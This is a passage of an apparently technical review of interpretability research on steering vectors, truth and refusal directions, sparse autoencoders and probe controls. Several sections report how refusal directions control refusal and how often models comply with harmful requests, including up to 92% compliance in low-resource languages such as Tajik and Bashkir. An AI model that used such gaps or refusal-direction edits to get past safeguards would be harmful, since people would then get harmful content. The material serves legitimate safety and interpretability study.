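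The perturbed vectors produced nearly the same scores. With ten random vectors per trait, the average gap was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that the researchers treated as negligible. For truthfulness, it was about 0.09 in both models. Using the first principal component of the activations as the vector also gave similar scores, although it pointed in a different direction. For sentiment in Llama, the two methods' vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the gap was only 0.19.

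But in a later test with other prompts, the gap for truthfulness and agreeableness rose to about 0.7, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers. The gap also compares the two steered models with each other and not with the unsteered one, so two vectors that point in partly opposite directions could get similar scores because neither has much effect on the classifier.

The logits also changed a good deal. When the random vector was as long as the steering vector, adding it moved Qwen's logits for truthfulness by 118, slightly more than the steering vector's 113. In Llama, the random vector moved them by 121 and the steering vector by 206. The researchers point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further than adding one, and that the ratio of the two shifts was always below 1, at around 0.7 for Qwen. But we would expect this ratio even if the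 model ignored no directions. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2 times that length apart, so replacing one with the other is a bigger change than adding one, and the expected ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71. The experiments therefore show that many vectors have about the same effect on a trait, but not that they have the same effect on the model's predictions.

The researchers also tried to estimate how many directions are ignored. Over 200 prompts, the activations in Llama's middle layer varied noticeably in only 59 of 4,096 dimensions. However, 200 prompts can't span more than 200 dimensions. Later layers also don't necessarily ignore the directions in which activations rarely vary, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not check this.

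Even with these weaknesses, the argument explains why successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents a concept, because part of the vector may contribute nothing. It also undermines the inference that two vectors at a wide angle must represent different concepts, which Joad and colleagues' refusal directions had already cast doubt on.

The argument does not show that steering vectors are meaningless. If v and v + v₀ have the same effect, the part they share is responsible for it, and that part is a real feature of how the network computes its output. A researcher can also use evidence other than steering to choose between them. The difference of means measures how a network's activations differ between two sets of prompts, regardless of its effect when added back in. Adding a random perturbation, by contrast, may push the activations to values that ordinary text would never produce.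 Requiring a direction to match the way activations vary would exclude most of the alternatives, though the direction would then depend on the prompts as well as on the network.

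## Can truth and refusal directions be traced to the training data?

If a finding holds for every distribution-equivalent model, meaning every model that makes the same predictions, it is a fact about those predictions. It is also a fact about the training text if the predictions match that text. Marconato and colleagues describe an ideal case where they match, in which two models are wide enough to represent the training distribution exactly and both reach the highest likelihood possible in training. Both models then predict the training distribution, so they are distribution-equivalent, and any property that equivalent models must share comes from the text.

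### Why the match is never exact

The first obstacle to tracing these directions to the training data is the model's width. If the table behind effective complexity were filled with log ratios from the text instead of from a model, a model of width d could match it only if the table had at most d independent columns. If every probability in the text were positive, a width one less than the vocabulary size would always be enough, because the context vector could list the log ratios. Language models are much narrower than that, so they have to compress the statistics of their text, and the result depends on the width as well as on the text.

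Training may also stop short of the best solution, a possibility that Marconato and colleagues set aside. It's hard to tell how far short, because a model's average loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the KL divergence between the text and the model, and nobody knows the entropy. As the logit-distance bounds showed, the KL divergence may have to be extremely small before it guarantees anything about context vectors.

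If a token never follows some context in the text, its log ratio is minus infinity. The softmax can't produce that value, so the model can only get closer to it by making its vectors longer. This means no set of vectors is best, and the direction in which they grow depends on the training algorithm.

For contexts that never occur in the training text, there are no next-token probabilities for a model to match. This matters for truth directions because researchers use false statements to find them. Few people have written "The city of Lyon is in Peru", so a model's response to that sentence is an extrapolation from other text. Two models could fit their training text perfectly and still extrapolate differently.

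Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, work out what the last layer would encode if a model did learn the distribution of its text. They assume that hidden concepts with a limited number of values, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. Under the diversity condition and some assumptions about how concepts relate to tokens, they prove that

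f(x) ≈ A · (the list of log p(c|x)) + b,

where the list has one entry for each possible combination of concepts c, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The approximation improves as the context and the next token together leave less doubt about the concepts. After "What a waste of an evening", for example, the context vector would reflect how likely it is that the writer's sentiment is negative, given how people write. The last layer would therefore track probabilities that belong to the text. But Liu and colleagues assume from the start that the model's predictions equal the true distribution, so the theorem covers only the ideal case.

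### Why the months form a circle

Other researchers use the statistics of the text to predict the geometry that a model will learn. In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other.

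Their theory concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these counts alone. For two words that appear together r times as often as chance would predict, define the score

M = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

The score is 0 when the words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they do so three times as often, and −1 when a third as often. If the vectors have enough entries, training makes the dot product of any two word vectors equal to the two words' score.

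Suppose the name of each of the four seasons has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. The vectors (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn have exactly these dot products, and any other solution is a rotation or reflection of this one. The seasons lie on a circle because the score depends only on how far apart two seasons are in the year, and the year wraps around.

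The same argument works for months. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia the score of two months depends mainly on how far apart they are. They proved that this implies the principal components of the vectors are sine and cosine waves over the year. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so a plot of the top two components shows a circle, and faster waves add ripples in other dimensions. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which the score depends only on the distance between two states produces components that vary slowly across the map. Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model both matched these predictions well.

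Karkada and colleagues then deleted the counts for every pair of months from the Wikipedia statistics and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, with May left out because it is also a common verb. The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the time of year affects a large share of the counts. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. A finding can therefore come from the text without depending on the sentences that mention the concept most directly.

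The deletion experiment used word embeddings, and the researchers did not retrain a language model on the altered text. The theory also relies on a property of word embedding models, in which the counts fix the dot products between word vectors and therefore the angles. A language model's predictions don't fix the angles, so a model with the same predictions could have a long ellipse instead of the circle. The circles in language models agree with the theory, but the theory doesn't prove that they must appear. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work that found that language models learn statistics about pairs of tokens before more complicated ones, which may explain why the geometry carries over.

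### How often a fact has to appear

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied when a model encodes factual relations linearly, using 25 relations such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they estimated a linear map from a middle-layer activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the final-layer activation that produces the answer ("trumpet"). This resembles the relational linearity that Marconato and colleagues define, but the map starts from a hidden layer. To score a map, they used it to edit the subject's activation and counted how often the model's answer changed to the intended one, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar".

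They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and two sizes of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers of all three published the training text, so Merullo and colleagues could count how often each subject appeared with its answer. The score correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of that count, more strongly than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). The average score rose above 0.9 once subject and answer had appeared together, on average, about this often:

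| Model | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 1,097 |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 1,998 |
| OLMo, 1 billion weights | 4,447 |

The thresholds held throughout training. If the pairs in a relation had already appeared often enough, the linear map worked well even in an early version of the model.

Both OLMo models learned from the same collection of text, Dolma, but the smaller one needed a relation's pairs to appear together more than twice as often before it encoded the relation linearly. A relation whose pairs appear together 3,000 times is above the larger model's threshold but below the smaller one's. The text therefore strongly influences whether a model encodes a relation linearly, but doesn't determine it alone. Knowing a fact doesn't guarantee that a model encodes the relation linearly either. With five examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo model named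 a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map for this relation scored only 0.44. The stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also used how well the linear maps work to predict how often a term appears in the training text. They trained a regression on one model and applied it to the other. The table shows how often the prediction was within a factor of ten of the real count. For comparison, a second regression used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers.

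| Quantity predicted | Using linear maps as well | Using accuracy and probabilities only | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of answers in GPT-J's text | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Frequency of answers in OLMo's text | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrences in GPT-J's text | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrences in OLMo's text | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The linear maps clearly help predict how often answers appear in GPT-J's training text, but for co-occurrences in OLMo's training text the method does no better than guessing the average. Individual predictions can be far off. The regression estimated that "Boötes", a constellation, appears 974,550 times in GPT-J's text, when the real number is 2,817. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Interpretability findings carry information about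 text that a developer has not released, but so far that information is rough.

These results are correlations. The researchers didn't change how often a fact appeared and retrain a model, so frequency might partly stand in for something else, such as how regular a relation is.

### What gradient descent adds

An earlier paper, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), attributes linear structure partly to the training algorithm. It also assumes that hidden concepts generate the text, but its concepts are yes-or-no, such as "male or female". It shows that the text alone can produce linear structure if the model's log odds for a concept are the same in every context that leaves the concept open. This strong condition holds when the concepts are independent of each other. The difference between the token vectors of "king" and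 "queen" is then parallel to the difference between those of "man" and "woman", at least within the space of those contexts.

Real concepts rarely meet the condition. But when Jiang and colleagues trained models on simulated text with randomly chosen probabilities, linear structure appeared anyway. They explain this using contexts that rule a token out, giving it zero probability in the text. Suppose the context vector is (1, 0) when the text has established that a person is male and (−1, 0) when it has established that the person is female. Let v be the token vector of "king" minus that of "queen". Then v needs a large positive first entry to make "queen" impossible in the first context and "king" impossible in the second. The second entry doesn't matter, so (100, 0) and (100, 500) work equally well.

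Each step of gradient descent changes v by a combination of the two context vectors. Both lie along the first axis, so only the first entry of v grows. If v starts at (0.1, 0.3) and the difference for "man" and "woman" starts at (0.2, −0.4), the two differences begin more than 130 degrees apart and slowly become parallel as their first entries grow. Jiang and colleagues prove that this happens when the context vectors are fixed. With further assumptions about the starting weights, they also prove that when context and token vectors train together, their differences for the same concept line up.

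The proofs cover a simplified part of the training problem, not a whole language model, but they show how the two explanations can work together. The text determines which tokens the model must separate. When several directions would work, gradient descent can select among them in the same way for many pairs of words.

### Why predicting text might require tracking truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how training text could produce truth directions. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write that the Earth is flat. If the hypothesis is right, a model that notices a false statement should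 become less confident that the next statement will be correct.

They built artificial data in which this is the only reason to track truth. Each example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random.

Consider a model that has memorised all the correct pairs but does not track truth. Its best strategy for the second attribute is to give the correct one a probability of ρ and spread the rest evenly. A model that also checks the first pair can be certain of the correct attribute after a true pair, and can guess evenly after a false one. When there are many possible attributes, checking saves −log ρ on true examples and −log(1 − ρ) on false ones. The average saving is

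−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ. Using logarithms to base 2, the saving is 1 bit per example when half the examples are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled whether each event happened. They kept the 71,274 labels that were certain, of which 2.09% were negative. The probability that two events from the same article were both negative was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if the labels were independent.

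This is weaker support than it looks, because labels within an article are only slightly correlated. Given one negative event, another event in the same article has about a 4.3% chance of being negative, compared with 2.1% overall. Knowing one label would reduce the uncertainty about another by roughly 0.0003 bits. If the labels within an article always matched, as in the artificial data, the reduction would be about 0.15 bits. An article has about 25 labelled events, so small reductions can add up, but the incentive to learn the pattern is still much smaller than in the artificial data. The labels also don't measure whether statements are false. An article that correctly reports that a meeting never took place contains a negative event but no falsehood.

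### How one layer can detect a false statement

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer on the artificial data and worked out how it detects false pairs. In a simplified version with fixed attention, the layer's output for a subject points towards its correct attribute and away from the subject itself. Its output for an attribute points towards the subject it belongs to and away from the attribute. Attention adds the two outputs, each of which has two components. These cancel if the attribute is correct, but all four remain if it is wrong.

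Suppose each part has length 1 and all the parts are at right angles to one another. Their sum then has length 0 after a true pair and length 2 after a false one. Let the rest of the activation, which includes the prediction for the next attribute, also have length 1 and be at right angles to the sum. The whole activation then has length 1 after a true pair and √5, or about 2.24, after a false one. Layer normalisation then rescales every activation to the same length. If that length is 1, the predicting part keeps length 1 after a true pair but shrinks to 0.45 after a false one. The logits are therefore larger after a true pair, and the model predicts more confidently.

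The rescaling done by normalisation also creates the truth direction. Before normalisation, the true pairs lie at one central point with the false pairs all around them, so no linear probe can separate the two. Afterwards, any component that all the activations share is smaller for false pairs, and a linear probe can use that difference to separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove both results for the simplified model. When they trained all the weights freely, probes again succeeded only after normalisation.

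Training had two phases. When 99% of the examples were true, the model memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches, but a probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500. The truth direction appeared later as the share of true examples rose, but it still appeared at 99.9%. At 100%, it did not appear in the fully trained model, although the simplified model with fixed attention did learn it.

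When 100% of the pairs in the training text are true, there are no false pairs to distinguish from true ones, so tracking truth does not reduce the loss. Whether a model has a truth direction then depends on its architecture. At 99%, false pairs occur and tracking truth reduces the loss, so the truth direction has a basis in the data.

### Truth in larger models

As a first step toward real language, Ravfogel and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 9 layers on short sentences about facts, such as where someone works. They built the co-occurrence into the data by pairing sentences that were both true or both false. The same two phases appeared, and the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly. They trained each model on a single relation, so they did not test whether one direction works for several relations, one of the more striking properties of truth directions in large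 models.

They then tested Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, a model trained on ordinary text. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the probability of the correct answer in a third sentence was about 4.5 times lower than after two true sentences. Steering with the difference of means from layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. The model's predictions depend on the truth of earlier statements, and the truth direction plays some part in this. But the experiment cannot show that co-occurrence in the training text produced the direction, because that would require training a comparable model on text without the pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction, probably not the only one.

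In this account, a statement counts as true if it gives the attribute that appears most often with its subject in the training text. If most of that text gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would classify Canberra as the error.

Measurements during training support the idea that truth directions come mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes scored close to chance on an untrained copy of Llama 3.1. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truth probes with a million labels at several stages of OLMo 3's training. In the 7-billion-weight version, the probes' error was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.111 in the finished base model. In the 32-billion-weight version, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072.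 Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, lowered the error further in both. These figures show when truth becomes easier to read from the activations, but not which part of the training text is responsible.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared truth and refusal directions before and after post-training in several model families. The truth direction was very similar in the base and post-trained models and could be used to steer either. The refusal direction differed between them, and the one from the base model had limited effect on the post-trained model.

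### Does refusal come from pretraining?

In *Refusal in Language Models* (2024), Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models, which have been through post-training and have between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Later researchers have questioned whether the direction is single. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists one team that found a cone of several dimensions, another that found several directions at right angles, and the work of Joad and colleagues. Whatever the exact shape, post-training is a plausible source because developers train chat models to refuse.

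*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) compared how base models and their chat versions respond to harmful and harmless requests. The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the refusal direction from the chat model also controlled refusal in the base model. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these models already had.

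This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Du's, because the two studies tested transfer in opposite directions. Kissane and colleagues applied a direction from the chat model to the base model, while Du reports weak transfer from the base model to the post-trained one. Both results would occur if post-training kept the old mechanism and added to it.

A model trained only to predict text might refuse requests because the text contains refusals. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include conversations in which ChatGPT declines requests. Kissane and colleagues therefore also tested the first LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, whose training text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It refused some requests too, but its refusal direction transferred less well between the base and chat versions, so post-training may have changed this model more.

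In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers added a result for Pythia, which was pretrained on a public dataset called the Pile. The 12-billion-parameter version refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, though many of its refusals were incoherent or claimed that it lacked the ability. Base models continue documents, and people wrote about assistants that decline requests long before chat models existed. Refusal in these models therefore at least partly reflects how text portrays assistants.

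The same Pythia base model refused 13% or 100% of the requests depending on a few sentences at the start of the prompt, so the claim that it refuses harmful requests is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect because the researchers changed the pretraining text. They trained one model on ordinary text and two others on versions that regularly included reflections on safety. Attempts to draw harmful completions out of the base models succeeded 9.89% of the time with ordinary text, and 2.92% and 1.01% with the altered text. None of the models had been through post-training, so the difference came from pretraining. But the study measured what the models wrote, which doesn't establish that the altered text produced a refusal direction like the one in chat models.

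### Rewards have no corpus

Post-training often begins with example conversations, which are still text for the model to imitate. It then usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. A common version adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If this training reached its ideal end point, the probability of a reply would be

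p(reply) ∝ p₀(reply) · exp(reward/β),

where p₀ is the starting model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model refuses a request half the time, and refusals earn a reward that is 2β higher than other replies. The odds of refusing are multiplied by e², or 7.4, and the refusal rate rises to 88%.

A chat model's output probabilities combine the statistics of its earlier training text with the effect of a reward that the developer chose, so they don't match those of any text that people wrote. Linear identifiability still applies to the chat model because it still ends in a softmax. But tracing a finding about refusal back to its source would require the rewards as well as the text.

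*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared official chat models and found that refusal varied widely. Mistral's 7-billion-weight chat model complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The researchers couldn't determine what caused the differences because the companies, like most developers, had not disclosed their training data or methods. Their main analysis used base models that they trained themselves.

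### Two reasons to refuse

Chat models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question concerns a person who doesn't exist. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked whether the same direction is involved. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, matched within each set in topic and form. One prompt asked for something the model couldn't know, one asked for something harmful, and the other two were ordinary versions of these that the model should answer. They tested chat versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, and a copy of each that they had further trained on both kinds of refusal.

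In each model they computed one direction for knowledge-based refusals and another for safety-based refusals. At the layer where the two were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. It was slightly lower in the copies with extra training, so the extra training did not create the overlap. The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared were less similar. Part of the difference may come from using matched prompts, which remove differences in topic and wording, and from choosing the most similar layer.

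A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts correctly. Son and colleagues conclude that the models first commit to refusing and then represent the reason in later layers.

If that is right, part of what researchers call the refusal direction concerns declining in general rather than harm. That part could have several sources in the training data, including text in which people say they don't know. The study can't separate these sources because all six models had already been through their developers' post-training. It also kept only prompts on which every model behaved as intended, so it covers the clearest cases.

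### Refusal in languages with little text

If refusal directions depend on training data, they should be weaker in languages where a model has seen less data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tests this with Qwen 2.5, a chat model with 14 billion weights. Wang and colleagues had found that refusal directions from one language carry over almost perfectly to others, but nearly all of their languages had plenty of text. Ivanova translated their prompts into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. She measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, and how often it still complied after she added the English refusal direction. She also measured how clearly its activations separated harmful from harmless requests, on a scale from 0 (overlapping) to 1 (well separated).

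| Language | Complied with harmful requests | Separation of harmful from harmless | Complied after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

The Belarusian refusal direction was nearly parallel to the English one and worked well in the other languages, though less well in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions differed from the English one and had little or no reliable effect, even in their own languages. A difference of means always produces some vector, so the method gives a "refusal direction" for Tajik whether or not the model has a refusal mechanism there, and it took further tests to show that this one does very little.

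The pattern fits the idea that refusal directions depend on the training data, but it doesn't show which data matters. The model may have seen too little Tajik in pretraining to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or its developer may have included almost no Tajik in the safety training. The English direction halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, so the later layers can produce refusals in those languages when something triggers them. Belarusian complicates the comparison because it is close to Russian, and the model may be drawing on Russian text. Running the same prompts through the base version of Qwen 2.5 would help. If the base model already separates harmful from harmless requests in Tajik, the gap is probably in the safety training.

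## Would an untrained or retrained network give the same finding?

Most interpretability methods, like the difference of means that gave a "refusal direction" for Tajik, return a result whether or not there is anything to find. Researchers can find out what a result depends on by repeating the analysis after changing one thing, such as randomising the network's weights, scrambling the labels a probe learns, or retraining the network from a different random start.

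*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a very large number of tests without correcting for chance. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as an untrained network.

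### Readable features in untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder, which holds one vector per feature, adds up the vectors of the active features. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and often find a common theme.

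In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained token vectors. As a negative control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

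To score each feature, a larger language model described it from example texts, then used the description to tell which examples had the right words marked. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control scored near chance. The randomised versions did noticeably worse only in the smaller models.

Most features in the randomised networks responded to only one or a few tokens. For example, one feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model responded to the word "trainers" whether it meant shoes, gym staff or medical training equipment. Features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, but the readability score did not reflect this difference.

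A likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the many possible words. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature vectors and z has only a few nonzero entries. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the feature vectors but keeps the same few features active. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make activations sparser, but leave open which effect matters more. In either case, a readable feature isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

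Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing models in which sparse autoencoders found far more structure in trained networks than in random ones, and they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders miss what a network has learned.

### Randomising the method

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature vectors, or the patterns that activate them, stayed at or near their random starting values. On standard tests, the restricted versions scored close to the trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for readability, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts such as which country Paris is in.

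However, the version that did best was not very random. Its feature vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a vector can do that and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start, which leaves a lot of room to learn. Autoencoders with completely frozen feature vectors scored 0.57–0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained ones. So learning does improve scores on these tests, but by less than the high scores suggest.

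Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three recovered 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the activations.

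### A statistical test for probes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that works for any method with a numerical score. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B randomised copies of it, and computes

p = (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network)/(B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper tried this on three kinds of linear probe:

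| Probe | Randomised copies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | All weights random | Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer clearly beat the random copies |
| Part of speech, in BERT | All weights random | Only the middle layers clearly beat the random copies |
| Latitude and longitude of named places, in Pythia-160M | Token vectors kept, later weights random | The final layers clearly beat the random copies |

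A randomised network still gives the word "awful" a recognisable vector, which is probably enough to guess the sentiment of many reviews. The trained network's advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

In the experiment on places, the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. But the token vectors are also trained, so this comparison measures only what the later layers add. Measuring what the whole network learned would require randomising the token vectors too.

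Truth probes pass a similar check, as the untrained copy of Llama 3.1 showed.

### Beating the random network is not enough

A finding can pass this test and still be one of many explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this non-identifiability as the deeper problem, and illustrates it with a network that has one input, 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B sees no change in the output and may conclude that A produces it. Another who switches off A may conclude that B does. Both explanations predict every output correctly, and they are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't settle which is right.

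Further interventions can separate these explanations. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation that mentions only B does not predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only A, leaving only the explanation that mentions both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, so the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence.

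### What probe accuracy measures

A probe is itself a model trained on labelled examples, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's part-of-speech accuracy minus its control-task accuracy.

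| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good until we compare them on the control task. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage may arise because probes can easily recognise individual words there.

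Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when transplanted. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

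### Why the text holds at least as much information as the network

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the choice between "the network encodes it" and "the probe learned it" is a false one. Let S be a sentence, R the vectors that a network computes from it, and T a property such as part of speech. Write I(T; R) for the information that R gives about T, in bits. The network computes R from S alone, and processing can't add information, so

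I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

A sentence already contains all the information about its grammar that any network's vectors could hold. If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, one could in principle reconstruct each sentence from its vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much of this information as the sentence does.

The assumption that different inputs get different vectors is mild, because two vectors of real numbers are almost never identical. It also holds for a network with random weights, so training doesn't increase the information in the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we could learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

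"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" measured how much more information BERT's vectors give than fixed word vectors, which represent only the word itself. For part of speech, BERT gave more information in only five of eleven languages, and in English it added 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For grammatical relations between words, BERT gave more in every language, but the largest gain, in English, was about 12%.

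In several languages, the estimated gain for part of speech was negative. The true gain in information can't be negative, since BERT's vectors also determine which word they stand for, so the probes had failed to extract information that was there. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make a property easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction precisely.

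A linear probe tests whether information is easy to extract in one sense, that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. As the Paris example showed, this can be true of a hidden layer in one network and false in another that makes the same predictions. A linear probe's accuracy on a hidden layer can therefore be a fact about one network, even though the information it recovers is in the text.

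Low selectivity is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the property, but think low selectivity leaves the matter open. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows why. Its method, which probes a model through a prompt, scored 74% on a control task with random labels. That score alone would make the method look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The random labels depend only on the word, and the model's vectors identify the word, so a high control score may reflect how clearly the model represents words rather than how much the probe can memorise.

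### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

Nielsen and colleagues' image classifiers arranged their classes differently when retrained, but a changed result can also come from the analysis method. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the method's effect by retraining the autoencoder from different random starting weights while keeping the network, the text and the order of the text the same.

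They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 32,000 features, 42% were shared, compared with 30% on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, with 131,000 features. Even after training nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, they found that about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

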